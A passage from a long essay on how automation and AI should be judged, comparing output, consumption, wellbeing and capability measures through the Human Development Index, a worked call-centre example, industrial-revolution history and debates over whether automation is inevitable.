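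The fully automated economy that Mechanize's founders want would satisfy some items on this list more clearly than others. An income of 150,000 dollars a year would secure health, property and time for play. Everybody would keep an equal right to look for work, but there would be no jobs. People could still use practical reason and meet others outside a job, as many retired people do. Full automation could be acceptable to someone who reads the entry on work as protecting people in whatever jobs exist, but not to someone who reads it as guaranteeing that jobs will exist.

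### The Human Development Index

The best-known measure based on this view is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq created it with Sen's help. Sen doubted that one number could capture so much, but Haq wanted a measure as crude as national income that paid more attention to people's lives.

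UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025) sets out the method. Each indicator becomes a score from 0 to 1, equal to the distance from a minimum divided by the distance between the minimum and a maximum. Income goes in as a logarithm, as consumption does in Jones and Klenow's formula. These are the 2023 figures for Benin, in West Africa:

| Indicator | Benin | Minimum and maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
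| Life expectancy at birth | 60.8 years | 20 and 85 | 0.628 |
| Schooling a child can expect | 10.4 years | 0 and 18 | 0.578 |
| Schooling adults have had | 3.2 years | 0 and 15 | 0.213 |
| National income per person | $3,806 | $100 and $75,000 | 0.550 |

The two schooling scores average 0.396. The index is then the geometric mean of health, education and income:

$$\text{HDI}=(0.628\times0.396\times0.550)^{1/3}=0.515$$

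Because the formula multiplies the scores, a very low one pulls the index down. Doubling Benin's income would raise its index to about 0.546, while doubling its adults' schooling would raise it to about 0.558. A country's rank on the index can therefore differ from its rank by income. According to UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Kuwait had more than twice Croatia's income per person in the 2019 figures but ranked 21 places lower, because Croatians lived three years longer and had more schooling.

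The index loses most of what made Sen's idea distinctive. It measures how long people live and study, which are functionings, but not what else they could have chosen. A teenager who leaves school to start a business lowers it as much as one who leaves because their parents cannot pay the fees. It also uses national averages. UNDP publishes separate indices for inequality, gender, poverty and pressure on the planet (United Nations, 2025), but far fewer people know them.

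The economist Martin Ravallion criticised the trade-offs hidden in the formula. In Benin, one more year of life expectancy raises the index by as much as an extra 355 dollars of income per person. In a country with an income of 60,000 dollars and a life expectancy of 80, the equivalent is about 6,750 dollars. Few people would defend valuing a year of life nineteen times as highly in the richer country, but nobody has to, because the published tables don't include these values.

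The index's most important omission for judging automation is work. If machines took over every job in Benin and average income, schooling and life expectancy stayed the same, the index would not change, even if one family owned all the machines.

### What the United Nations made of AI

UNDP's yearly reports cover much more than the index, and the 2025 report, *A matter of choice*, applies the capability view to AI. It rejects forecasts that deduce the future of work from what machines can do, and considers instead what people could choose to do with the technology. It calls for AI that helps workers rather than replacing them, and for tests that measure how much an AI system contributes to human development as well as how well it performs. It also calls for schools and clinics to adapt their services to each person, with teachers and health workers still in charge.

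The report draws on a survey of more than 21,000 people in 21 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. On average across the countries, 61 percent expected AI to augment their work and 51 percent expected it to automate some of it; many expected both. Respondents also reported how much control they felt they had over their lives and how much they expected to have in five years, as AI becomes part of everyday life. Older people expected to lose more control than younger people did.

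That question comes closer to capability than anything in the HDI. But it measures how much control people expect to have, so it has the weakness Sen found in the Calcutta survey. Young people may have grown used to apps deciding things for them.

The sharpest criticism of UNDP's report concerns the word "choice" in its title. Juan Grigera, who studies technology and development at King's College London, argues that a worker dismissed by an algorithm has no share in the choices UNDP describes (King's Global Affairs, 2026, *The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?*). He also thinks the report gives far too little attention to the companies that build and control AI. According to UNDP's own report, one company makes 92 percent of the chips used to train AI, and three providers hold 67 percent of the cloud computing market.

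He also doubts that augmentation is always good for the worker. An architect who tests designs with generative software has more room for judgement than before, while a council officer who now approves machine-written replies to residents instead of writing them has less. Official statistics could count both as augmented. He is not persuaded by UNDP's favourite example, the continued demand for radiologists, which he attributes to limits on training places and staff shortages. These doubts are a useful correction, because the capability view should favour a tool only if it leaves its user with more to decide or to do.

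UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), published on 1 December, turns from AI to people and nature. It reports that the world's HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. Outside the pandemic years, that is the slowest rise since the index began. At this pace the world will reach the "very high" category around 2060 instead of around 2030. AI spread quickly during the same period, but the index can't show whether it helped, because years of schooling and life expectancy respond slowly to almost any change.

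### Machines that give and take options

The washing machine is the easiest kind of automation to defend. *Engines of Liberation* (2005), by the economists Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu, cites an American test from the 1940s in which a farm wife took about four hours to wash a load of laundry by hand and 41 minutes with electric equipment. The machine widened her options, since she could still wash by hand.

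Whether she could use the time for something else depended on other people. The sociologist Joann Vanek found in 1974 that American women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s, although their homes had far more machines by then. Families had come to expect cleaner clothes and houses. Sen quotes a similar observation by Adam Smith, that a labourer in eighteenth-century Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Many American employers also refused to hire married women before the Second World War. In Sen's notation, the machine enlarged $X$, the goods a family could get, while custom and employers limited $F$, what a woman could do with them.

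A service that people can reach only through an app may reduce some people's options from the start. Suppose a bank closes the last branch in a town and moves everything to its app. A nurse who works days and could never get to the branch during opening hours can now pay a bill at midnight. A retired man with failing sight and no smartphone used to pay his bills at the counter, and now his daughter pays them. The bills are still paid on time, so his functionings look much the same. But he has lost the ability to pay them himself, without his daughter knowing how much he spends.

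The retired man's situation is not unusual. UNDP found very little internet use among older people, and gaps in access for disabled people and for poor people with little education. Nobody had to intend the harm. The branch stayed open while only a few customers used the app, but it became too expensive to run as more of them switched. Sen saw the same process with cars and refrigerators. Where most families own a car, bus services may become so bad that a family without a car is worse off than it would have been in a poorer country, because it needs more goods to do the same things.

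A bank can avoid most of this by keeping a phone line staffed by people, as Virgin Media O2 has done alongside its voice agent. But if the wait for a person went from five minutes to fifty, the capability sets of customers who cannot deal with the voice agent would shrink, even though the company's website still listed the phone line.

### Skills that fade

Some automation narrows people's options by depriving them of practice. The best-measured case so far comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) followed four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. The software highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

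The researchers compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. They found a growth in six fewer patients per hundred after using the tool for only a few months.

The study did not assign patients at random, so the software may not have caused the whole drop. The clinics did nearly 1,400 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, against about 800 in the earlier one, and busier doctors may miss more. Patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record. One study of 19 doctors is not enough to show how fast skills fade in other jobs. Still, the decline was large and fast enough to justify a randomised trial.

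Even if the drop is real, clinics may still be right to keep the software. Patients care whether the doctor finds the growth, and a doctor who works with a good tool every day may find more growths than one who never had it. The drop harms patients whose doctor has to work without the tool, perhaps because it has broken down or the doctor has moved to a hospital that never bought it. It also limits where the doctor can work well. A clinic could reduce the harm by switching the software off for some examinations, as pilots practise flying by hand.

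People have given up many skills without regret, such as long division or starting a fire with flint. The capability view allows for this, but it requires somebody to say which skills matter, and critics' objections start with that requirement.

### Whose list?

The most practical complaint is that the view doesn't specify how much weight each option should get. Sen's standard is easy to apply when a change adds options and removes none, as with a voice agent that leaves the human phone line exactly as good as it was, because nobody has to decide which options matter most. But most automation adds some options and removes others, and the economist Robert Sugden, reviewing Sen's work in 1993, asked how anyone could use the theory to compare such cases.

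Sen had already admitted in 1979 that combining capabilities into one index was a serious problem, and that the weights would depend on a society's culture. He later argued that people can often rank two situations without agreeing on exact weights. Suppose a town scores both getting help with a broken router and having control at work from 0 to 1. A voice agent raises help by 0.3 and lowers control by 0.2. If $w$ is the weight on help, the overall change is

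$$0.3w-0.2(1-w)=0.5w-0.2$$

This is positive whenever $w$ is above 0.4. Residents who all put the weight above a half can agree that the change is an improvement, even if they disagree about the exact weight. If their weights run from 0.2 to 0.8, they can't agree, and the theory doesn't rank the change. Sen preferred an incomplete ranking to a complete one based on agreement that doesn't exist. The calculation also hides a judgement about how to weigh the customers' gain in help against the advisers' loss of control.

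Other critics say that any list covertly favors one ideal of life. Nussbaum's entries on practical reason and political participation may appeal more to a university professor than to a nun who has promised obedience. Nussbaum replies that the list protects options that people are free to turn down, so someone with enough food may still fast and someone with the right to vote may choose not to. She presents the list as a minimum that people with different religions and philosophies could all accept for their own reasons, and it leaves them to decide how to live beyond that minimum.

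Guaranteeing everyone an option works well for food and votes, because one person's use of it rarely burdens others much. It is harder for work. Keeping meaningful jobs available to everybody might mean holding back machines that would make services cheaper, so people who don't want to work would pay more to preserve an option that only others want. A society that guarantees this option is therefore making a judgment about how much work matters.

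Sen replied that the public should decide. In articles published in 2004 and 2005, he objected to theorists drawing up one fixed list without public discussion, though he accepted lists made for particular purposes. He pointed out that when India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on elementary education and basic health and not worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. Since the internet arrived, access to it has become an important capability for Indians. A list fixed in 1947 would probably have left out internet access, and the retired man in the town without a branch would have had no claim under it.

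Nussbaum's list can change too, and she has revised it. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), she objects that freedom in general is too vague to defend anybody. A factory owner's freedom to film every movement on the shop floor conflicts with the workers' freedom from being watched, and somebody has to decide which one counts. She also worries about leaving the choice to a public whose wants have adapted to their circumstances. A vote at Jayamma's kiln might have kept brick moulding as men's work. Sen answers that people stop taking such things for granted through open argument, but this depends on Jayamma being able to speak and on the men having some reason to listen.

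One can accept capability as the standard and still reject Nussbaum's conclusions about what follows. Robeyns (2016), in *Capabilitarianism*, criticises Nussbaum for describing the whole approach as if it included parts of her own theory, such as the duties she gives to governments. On Robeyns's account, a trade union or a bank could use capabilities to judge a new machine without adopting Nussbaum's list of ten or asking the state to enforce it.

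The disagreement between Sen and Nussbaum matters little in the bank case, because both would count managing one's own money as important, and any serious public discussion would include older people. It matters much more for full automation, because under Sen's approach a society could debate openly and conclude that the chance to have a job no longer belongs among the capabilities it protects. Nussbaum would allow a country to set a low threshold for that capability, but not to remove it from the list by vote.

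## One automation decision judged by all four definitions

The choice between definitions would matter much less if all four ranked decisions in the same order, because a company could then use whichever was easiest to measure. An invented decision, with numbers simple enough to check by hand, shows when the definitions agree and disagree.

Suppose a call centre employs 100 advisers at $40,000 a year. The company replaces them all with software that costs $1.0 million a year and handles the same calls equally well. Over the next year, 60 advisers work in new jobs at $34,000 and 40 find no work. The wage bill was $4.0 million, so the company saves $3.0 million. Half goes to customers through lower prices and half to the owners. The average customer has an income of $80,000 and the average owner $160,000. The example ignores taxes and unemployment benefits at first.

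### Output and consumption

The company still answers the calls, so total output changes only through the advisers' next work and the resources the software uses. If wages match the value of what people produce, the 60 advisers in new jobs add $2.04 million. The software uses $1.0 million worth of engineers' time, chips and electricity that could have made something else. Output therefore rises by $1.04 million.

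Total consumption rises by the same amount if everybody spends what they receive, but the gains and losses go to people with very different incomes. The table also shows the result if a dollar counts in inverse proportion to the income of the person who gains or loses it, as the logarithm in Jones and Klenow's formula implies for small changes.

| Group | Change in income | Weight per dollar | Weighted change |
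|---|---|---|---|
| 60 advisers in new jobs | −$0.36m | 1 | −$0.36m |
| 40 advisers without work | −$1.60m | 1 | −$1.60m |
| Customers | +$1.50m | 0.5 | +$0.75m |
| Owners | +$1.50m | 0.25 | +$0.375m |
| Total | +$1.04m | | about −$0.84m |

The weights turn a gain into a loss. They also understate the loss, because the same weight applies to every dollar the 40 advisers lose. The advisers lose their whole wage, including the first few thousand dollars, which matter far more than the last few thousand.

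The UK government's *Green Book* (2026) uses a slightly steeper formula, in which a group's weight is the national median income divided by the group's own income, raised to the power of 1.3. With the advisers' weight set to 1, the customers' weight falls to 0.41 and the owners' to 0.16, and the total becomes a loss of $1.10 million. Officials who apply weights must also present the unweighted total, so a minister would see both this loss and the unweighted gain of $1.04 million.

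An advocate of output can reply that customers and owners gain $3.0 million while the advisers lose $1.96 million, so the winners could repay the losers in full and still have $1.04 million left. Economists call a change that passes this test a Kaldor–Hicks improvement. If the winners did pay, the weighted total would become a gain of $0.39 million. But the test requires only that compensation be possible, and in this example nobody has to pay it.

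### Subjective wellbeing

To count WELLBYs, we need the effect of income on life satisfaction and the separate effect of unemployment. Purely for illustration, we assume 0.25 points for each unit of log income and −0.7 points for unemployment. The income changes of customers, owners and re-employed advisers add up to 18.4 log units, which adds 4.6 WELLBYs. Unemployment among the other 40 advisers subtracts 40 × 0.7 = 28. The total is about −23, before counting their lost income.

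HM Treasury uses 1.96 for log income and estimates −0.46 for unemployment, which brings the total to +18. Most of the change comes from the income coefficient, which is nearly eight times larger. With 1.96 for income and −0.7 for unemployment, the total would still be about +8.

HM Treasury's formula for the extra income that would make up for a harm helps in judging the two sets of figures. With the Treasury's figures, an adviser on $40,000 would need about $10,600 a year on top of full pay to be as satisfied without a job as with one. With the illustrative figures, the adviser would need about $618,000. That is hard to believe, so 0.25 is probably too low a value for income's effect on satisfaction here. The true effect could still be well below 1.96, and HM Treasury warns that its money values are very sensitive to the size of this effect.

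However, the total of +18 leaves out the 40 advisers' lost wages. If we include them and assume the state pays the advisers half their old wage, using taxes on people who earn $80,000, the total falls to −56 on HM Treasury's figures and −33 on the illustrative ones. A high income coefficient makes losing a wage look much worse, as well as making lower prices look better.

Compensation would not settle the question as clearly as it did for consumption, because the size of the harm that money does not repair is still in dispute. If customers and owners fully replaced every adviser's lost pay, the total would be about +1 on HM Treasury's figures and −26 on the illustrative ones.

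### Capability

The capability view does not give a total, only a profile of the options each group gains and loses.

| Group | Options gained | Options lost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A little more to spend, and help at any hour | Speaking to a person, if the company closes the human phone line |
| 60 advisers in new jobs | Perhaps a kind of work they had not tried | The old job, and whatever the missing $6,000 paid for |
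| 40 advisers without work | Free time, if they can afford to use it | Choosing to work, and much that depended on the wage, such as renting a home alone |
| Owners | More to spend or invest | Almost none |

A town that followed Sen might not agree on the weights, but Nussbaum would give a firmer answer. If losing the wage pushes some of the 40 below her minimum for health or control over their lives, no number of slightly cheaper phone bills makes up for it. Decent benefits would remove part of her objection, though she would still want the 40 to have a real chance of finding work.

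### If everybody finds work at once

Now suppose all 100 advisers move straight into new jobs at $40,000. They add $4.0 million of output, and the software still uses $1.0 million.

| Standard | 60 find work at $34,000, 40 find none | All 100 find work at $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +$1.04m | +$3.0m |
| Consumption, unweighted | +$1.04m | +$3.0m |
| Consumption, weighted | −$0.84m | +$1.1m |
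| WELLBYs, illustrative figures | −23, or −33 with lost wages and benefits | +7 |
| WELLBYs, HM Treasury's figures | +18, or −56 with lost wages and benefits | +55 |
| Capability | Large losses for the 40 | No large losses, if callers can still reach a person |

The software, the saving and the standards are the same in both columns. The definitions conflict in one column and agree in the other because the advisers fare differently in finding new work. Much of the disagreement about this call centre is therefore about how fast people find new jobs and how well those jobs pay.

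The *Green Book* tells officials to look for "switching values", the points at which a changed assumption reverses the verdict. Suppose the new jobs still pay $34,000, benefits stay at half the old wage, and only the number of advisers who find work changes. Output rises if at least 30 of the 100 find work, and weighted consumption rises if at least 79 do. The WELLBY total turns positive at 89 on HM Treasury's figures and at 97 on the illustrative ones. The software therefore fails all three standards below 30 and passes all three from 97, while between those numbers the verdict depends on the standard used.

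The results also depend on counting only the first year. Suppose that all 100 advisers earn $34,000 a year from the second year on and the saving continues. Weighted consumption makes up its first-year loss by the end of the second year. The WELLBY total recovers during the fourth year on HM Treasury's figures, but takes more than a decade on the illustrative figures. A minister who looks five years ahead may therefore approve a change that a union looking one year ahead opposes, even if both use the same standard. The advisers never recover in this version, since each still earns $6,000 a year less than before.

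### Work people hate and work people enjoy

The example has so far treated answering calls as neither pleasant nor unpleasant. In the version where everybody finds work at the same pay, the advisers may have hated the calls. If their new jobs suit them better by 0.25 points, roughly the difference HM Treasury lists between jobs with and without great variety, that adds 25 WELLBYs and raises the total on the illustrative figures from +7 to +32. If they enjoyed the calls and their new jobs are worse by the same amount, the total falls to −18 instead. On HM Treasury's figures the total is positive either way, at +80 or +30.

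Output and consumption are identical in both versions. An hour with a furious customer has the same value as an hour with a grateful one if the company pays the same for both. Economists can point out that employers usually have to pay more for nasty jobs, so wages reflect part of the unpleasantness when workers have several offers to choose from. This is much less true in a town with one large employer.

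On the capability view, automating tasks that get workers shouted at does them no harm, provided their wage continues, but automating work they like and are good at is a loss to them even if they move to another job on the same pay.

Here the definitions can conflict even when nobody is unemployed. Whenever a company automates part of a job, it chooses which part. Software could handle the repetitive calls that bore everyone, or the easy, friendly ones, leaving the advisers with the rest, as Whitehead described in South Africa. The two plans could save the same amount of money and produce the same output, but give the advisers very different working days.

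### Whole countries

Broader measures of progress mostly track income across countries. Jones and Klenow extended their consumption-based welfare measure from 13 countries to 152, using cruder data, and found a correlation with income of 0.96. In nine countries, over periods between the 1980s and 2000s, growth in the measure and growth in income had a correlation of 0.97.

These figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. Consumption is the main component of the welfare measure and makes up most of income, so the two are bound to move together. Also, when one country has 64 times the income of another, a 35 percent disagreement between the two measures hardly shows on the chart. The growth correlation depends a good deal on Russia, which grew by 9 percent a year after its 1998 crisis. Without Russia, it falls to about 0.87.

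Income and welfare grew at different rates. Indonesia's income grew by only 0.4 percent a year between 1993 and 2006, but its welfare grew by 2.7 percent, mainly because people lived about five years longer. In the United States, longer working hours and greater inequality reduced welfare growth by about 0.4 percentage points a year between 1984 and 2006, though longer lives more than made up for this. In all nine countries, however, both income and welfare rose, so either definition would show that things had improved between the start and end of these periods.

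But a national total combines the effects of thousands of decisions. Some call centres could have made their workers worse off while better medicine and cheaper goods made up for it elsewhere. So the agreement between countries shows little about how often the definitions conflict when applied to a single machine.

### Britain's early factories

In Britain between 1760 and 1800, GDP per head rose slightly, but welfare fell by about 0.3 percent a year. These estimates come from *Optimism or pessimism?* (Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong, 2021), which applied Jones and Klenow's method to the English. Life expectancy rose by five years, which more than made up for falling real wages, but longer hours and growing inequality outweighed that gain. Welfare then grew by almost 0.7 percent a year until 1850, when it was 22 percent higher than in 1760. That gain was about a fifth smaller than the gain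 in GDP per head. *Industrialization, health and human welfare* (Gallardo Albarrán, 2022) reports that the working year lengthened from roughly 2,500 hours to 3,200.

A worker who started in a mill in 1760 could have spent their whole working life in the period of decline, which an economist looking only at GDP would have called slow progress.

The better-known puzzle comes slightly later. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) estimates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 percent. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Allen argues that new machines raised the demand for capital and so its owners' profits. The owners reinvested those profits, and wages began to rise as well once there was enough capital to go with the new technology. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose by 123 percent and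 output per worker by 90 percent.

Historians dispute nearly every part of this account. Using newer data, Crafts (2020), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, put the rise in output per worker at about 38 percent. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose 16 percent and real wages rose 12 percent, a small gap for half a century. Crafts also found that workers' share of national income hardly changed. Cotton cloth and other exports were getting cheaper, so wages kept up with the prices of what Britain made, though not always with the prices of what workers bought. Crafts cites, but does not prefer, other estimates that real wages rose 35 or 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, rather than 12 percent. Allen's figures also show real wages growing slowly between 1760 and 1800, when Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong have them falling.

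Machines may not have been the main cause of the wage stagnation either. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) attributes it to rapid population growth. *Labour-Friendly Steam Power* (Ridolfi, Salvo and Weisdorf, 2026) finds that French industries adopting steam power in the mid-nineteenth century created jobs and raised wages. The English case is good evidence that income and welfare can diverge for decades, but weaker evidence that automation causes the divergence.

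### Healthy years in Northern America

The definitions also diverge in recent data. GDP per person in Northern America, mainly the United States and Canada, grew strongly between 2000 and 2020. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, reports that healthy life expectancy there stopped improving in the early 2010s and began to fall even before the COVID-19 pandemic. Good health is a functioning, so under the capability view this would be a setback even though output grew. The report also shows that income per person grew in Eastern Africa while biodiversity declined, a loss that counts under the four definitions only if it affects people's lives.

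Automation may have contributed to the fall in healthy years, since some American research links industrial robots to deaths from drugs and alcohol. But diet, health care and the supply of opioids also changed over the same period, and the chart cannot separate these causes. It does show that a country can get richer for most of a decade without its people getting healthier.

### What would settle the question

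To find out how often the definitions conflict, researchers would have to follow many automation decisions and judge the results of each by all four definitions. A company introducing software gradually could help by choosing at random which sites get it first. Tax records would show what displaced workers earn over the next five years. Surveys before and after the software arrives would record life satisfaction and whether people felt they had a choice of work. Researchers would also need data on prices, profits and the customers who cannot use the software.

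One call centre would be far too small to measure how automation affects its staff's life satisfaction. Suppose automation lowers the staff's average rating by 0.2 points, and ratings typically vary between people by about 2 points. A simple comparison would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, though interviewing the same people before and after would reduce that number. The surveys of AI at work have thousands of respondents, but they leave out people who have lost their jobs, and most of the verdicts in the example depended on those people's losses.

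Companies that expect bad results may refuse to take part, so a government might have to require a sample of firms to report. Researchers should also publish their weights and coefficients before they see the results, since a different income coefficient can easily reverse a verdict, as in the example. They could then count how many decisions raise output but lower weighted consumption, wellbeing or the options of the worst-off group. The count would depend heavily on how many displaced workers found new jobs and at what pay, so researchers should collect those figures first.

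## Whether a society can choose what to automate

Measuring what automation does to people is useful only if somebody can act on the results. If machines will take over the same tasks at the same time whatever anybody decides, a society's arguments about the meaning of progress will change nothing. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, come close to this view. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't stop it from reaching the valley floor.

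### The argument for inevitability

Barnett and colleagues start from the claim that people discover technologies rather than design them. On their account, each invention needs earlier ones, and once those exist, somebody soon takes the next step. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. Barnett and colleagues think AI fits the pattern, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, about two years after enough computing power to do so became available.

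These coincidences are good evidence that no single inventor matters much, but weaker evidence about whole societies, because Hall and Héroult both lived in industrial countries with electricity, patents and buyers for light metal. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out anything that nobody invented. Luke Drago, who co-founded a start-up that builds AI for individual users, argues in *Technocalvinism* that even language models depended on decisions that made little commercial sense at the time. Google published its design for the transformer, on which today's models rest, and donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. A claim of a few years would be easier to defend, since several groups were already working on similar ideas.

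The next premise is that isolated societies end up with the same technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, money and a standing army, although their ancestors had been separate from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues say distant civilisations also invented the wheel independently. Drago replies that people in ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but never on carts, even though the Maya built raised roads, one over sixty miles long. Some historians blame the lack of animals to pull carts, but Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs.

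Porters may have been cheaper on that terrain. That would support Barnett and colleagues, because it would mean that societies adopt whatever pays. But what pays depends on local wages, roads and laws, which a society partly determines.

Barnett and colleagues then address the obvious counterexamples. Governments held back nuclear power, but they could burn coal or gas instead. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so states built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Human cloning looks like a real case of restraint, but it would take decades to give any country an advantage and has been possible for only about a generation. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming gains.

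Governments could not keep nuclear weapons from existing, but they greatly influenced how many states got them and what those states did with them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them now. The world's stock has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

Drago also questions the energy example, because developing substitutes for fossil fuels was a choice. Governments subsidised wind and solar power for years before they could compete, and both are now often the cheapest source of new electricity. He exaggerates in saying that renewables supply close to half the world's electricity, since they supply about a third, but his argument doesn't depend on that figure.

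He calls the whole thesis unfalsifiable because, if people forgo a technology, a determinist can always say that its advantage was too small or too slow. That objection is fair when the advantage is judged afterwards, but a determinist could meet it by rating each technology's advantage in advance. AI would then score very high, so the determinist argument is strongest for AI, the technology at issue here.

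In the last step, Barnett and colleagues imagine two ways to improve a task, cleaning rooms. One is to give a cleaner better tools, such as a vacuum or a robotic arm, and the other is to build a humanoid robot that does the whole job. A cleaner with better tools must still be present in every room, but a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job, so they see tools that assist people as only a stage on the way to machines that replace them.

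Drago replies that there are more individual customers for tools that assist people than firms wanting to automate, so those tools could improve faster through use, as solar panels did. He concedes that this market would shrink if people lost their wages. He was writing in 2025, when AI agents worked badly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes major gains in coding and professional work since then, so his prediction that assisting tools will stay competitive for a long time now looks weaker.

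A narrower fault of the room example is that it explains only why a company that sells clean rooms would prefer robots once they are cheap. A nursing home might still keep its cleaners, because for some residents the cleaner is the only person who stops to talk.

### Existence, timing and tasks

"Automation is inevitable" can mean that a technology will exist, that it will arrive at a certain time, or that people will give it certain tasks. The evidence from simultaneous invention mostly supports the first claim. A society that wants to protect call-centre advisers' jobs doesn't need to dispute it, since software that can answer the phone already exists.

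Barnett and colleagues accept that barriers can delay a technology. They also urge people to speed up automation so that medical cures could reach people alive today. That appeal makes sense only if people can change when automation arrives, which implies that they can also delay it.

How a change happens can matter as well as when. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts that technology largely shapes how societies work but argues that choices still matter. Keller argues that Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. Keller doesn't favor delay in general, arguing that slowing the arrival of self-driving cars would lead to more deaths and that much resistance to automation comes from professions protecting their own income.

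Which tasks a society automates depends partly on how much it costs to keep people doing them. Suppose software alone can settle a call for 10p, and an adviser with a good tool can settle it for £1. A country that wants to keep the adviser must find the extra 90p a call, or £900,000 for a million calls, through a tax, a subsidy or a rule that makes customers pay. Someone who judges progress by output would call this waste, while someone who judges it by capability might think it worth paying. A society's definition of progress can therefore still affect what it automates, but acting on some definitions will cost more as the software gets cheaper.

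Foreign competition makes it even more expensive to limit automation in some industries. A government can apply a rule about human advisers to every company that serves British customers, wherever the call is answered. But if it limits automation in a factory that exports, foreign buyers can switch to a rival abroad that has automated.

### Managers, machinists and numerical control

The historian David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) is the best-known account of managers choosing one kind of automation over another. After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate the machine tools that cut metal parts. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made one part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, and the machine then replayed the tape to make copies. With numerical control, a programmer in an office turned a drawing into numbers that guided the machine,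 while a worker on the shop floor loaded and watched it.

General Electric developed record-playback in the late 1940s but did little with it. The US Air Force paid for numerical control, which MIT engineers demonstrated in 1952, and later bought the machines for its contractors. Noble argued that managers also preferred numerical control because it moved decisions about speed and method from machinists to the office, at a time of strong unions and frequent strikes. On his account, record-playback was cheaper and kept skill on the shop floor, but lost for reasons that had little to do with cost.

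Economists object that if record-playback was cheaper, a small workshop or a foreign rival with no union to fight could have adopted it and undercut everybody else. Noble answers that the Air Force was paying, so for years neither method faced much market competition. But numerical control had technical advantages. Aircraft needed curved parts that machinists could not cut accurately by hand. A recording also reproduced the machinist's errors, and a small change in the design could require the machinist to cut the part again.

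Numerical control also removed less skill than Noble feared. Once manufacturers built small computers into the machines in the 1970s, many machinists wrote or edited the programs themselves. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson count numerically controlled machining among the new kinds of skilled factory work that spread between 1940 and 1980.

Managers would probably have adopted numerical control for complicated aircraft parts whoever they were. For simpler work, the outcome was more open and depended partly on who paid for the research. The clearest sign that firms had a choice is that they divided the work around the same machine in different ways, with programming done in the office at one plant and on the shop floor at another.

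Acemoglu and colleagues also describe how a firm could profit from an inefficient machine. Suppose a very profitable firm pays a machinist £40 an hour because its workers have won a share of the profits, and the machinist could earn only £30 elsewhere. A machine that does the same work for £35 saves the firm £5 an hour, but the economy loses £5 because it spends £35 to free up labour worth £30. Economists call the machinist's extra £10 a rent. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn rents, which fits Noble's suspicion better than his own account of costs does. A competitor could undercut the firm by hiring machinists at £30, so the effect should last longest where the whole industry pays similarly high wages.

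### How prices, taxes and ageing steer invention

Noble's story is about one technology. Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change, which he set out around 2000, is about invention in general. Inventors have to decide whose work to improve, and they earn more from some choices than others. In a simple version with two groups of workers, the profit from inventing tools for group 1, compared with group 2, is

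$$\frac{V_1}{V_2}=\left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{1/\beta}\times\frac{N_1}{N_2}$$

Here $p$ is the price of what each group makes, $N$ is the size of the group, and $\beta$ is the workers' share of the income from making it. A larger group means more buyers for the tools. But it also produces more, which lowers the price of its goods and makes the tools less valuable.

Suppose group 1 doubles in size and $\beta$ is two thirds. If the price of its goods falls by 10 percent, inventing technology for the group becomes 71 percent more profitable, but if the price falls by 40 percent, it becomes 7 percent less profitable. Acemoglu used this reasoning to suggest that the rise in the number of American graduates had itself encouraged inventors to design technology for graduates.

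Scarce labour has a different effect when an invention replaces workers, because a robot is worth most where the people it replaces are hard to find. Factory work relies heavily on middle-aged people, so Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this in *Demographics and Automation* (2022) by comparing how fast countries were ageing. They measured ageing by the ratio of people aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55. Between 1993 and 2014, a rise of 10 percentage points in that ratio went with about 0.9 more robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with an average increase of about 3 across countries. Ageing accounted for roughly a third of the differences between countries in robot adoption, and fast-ageing countries also patented more automation technology.

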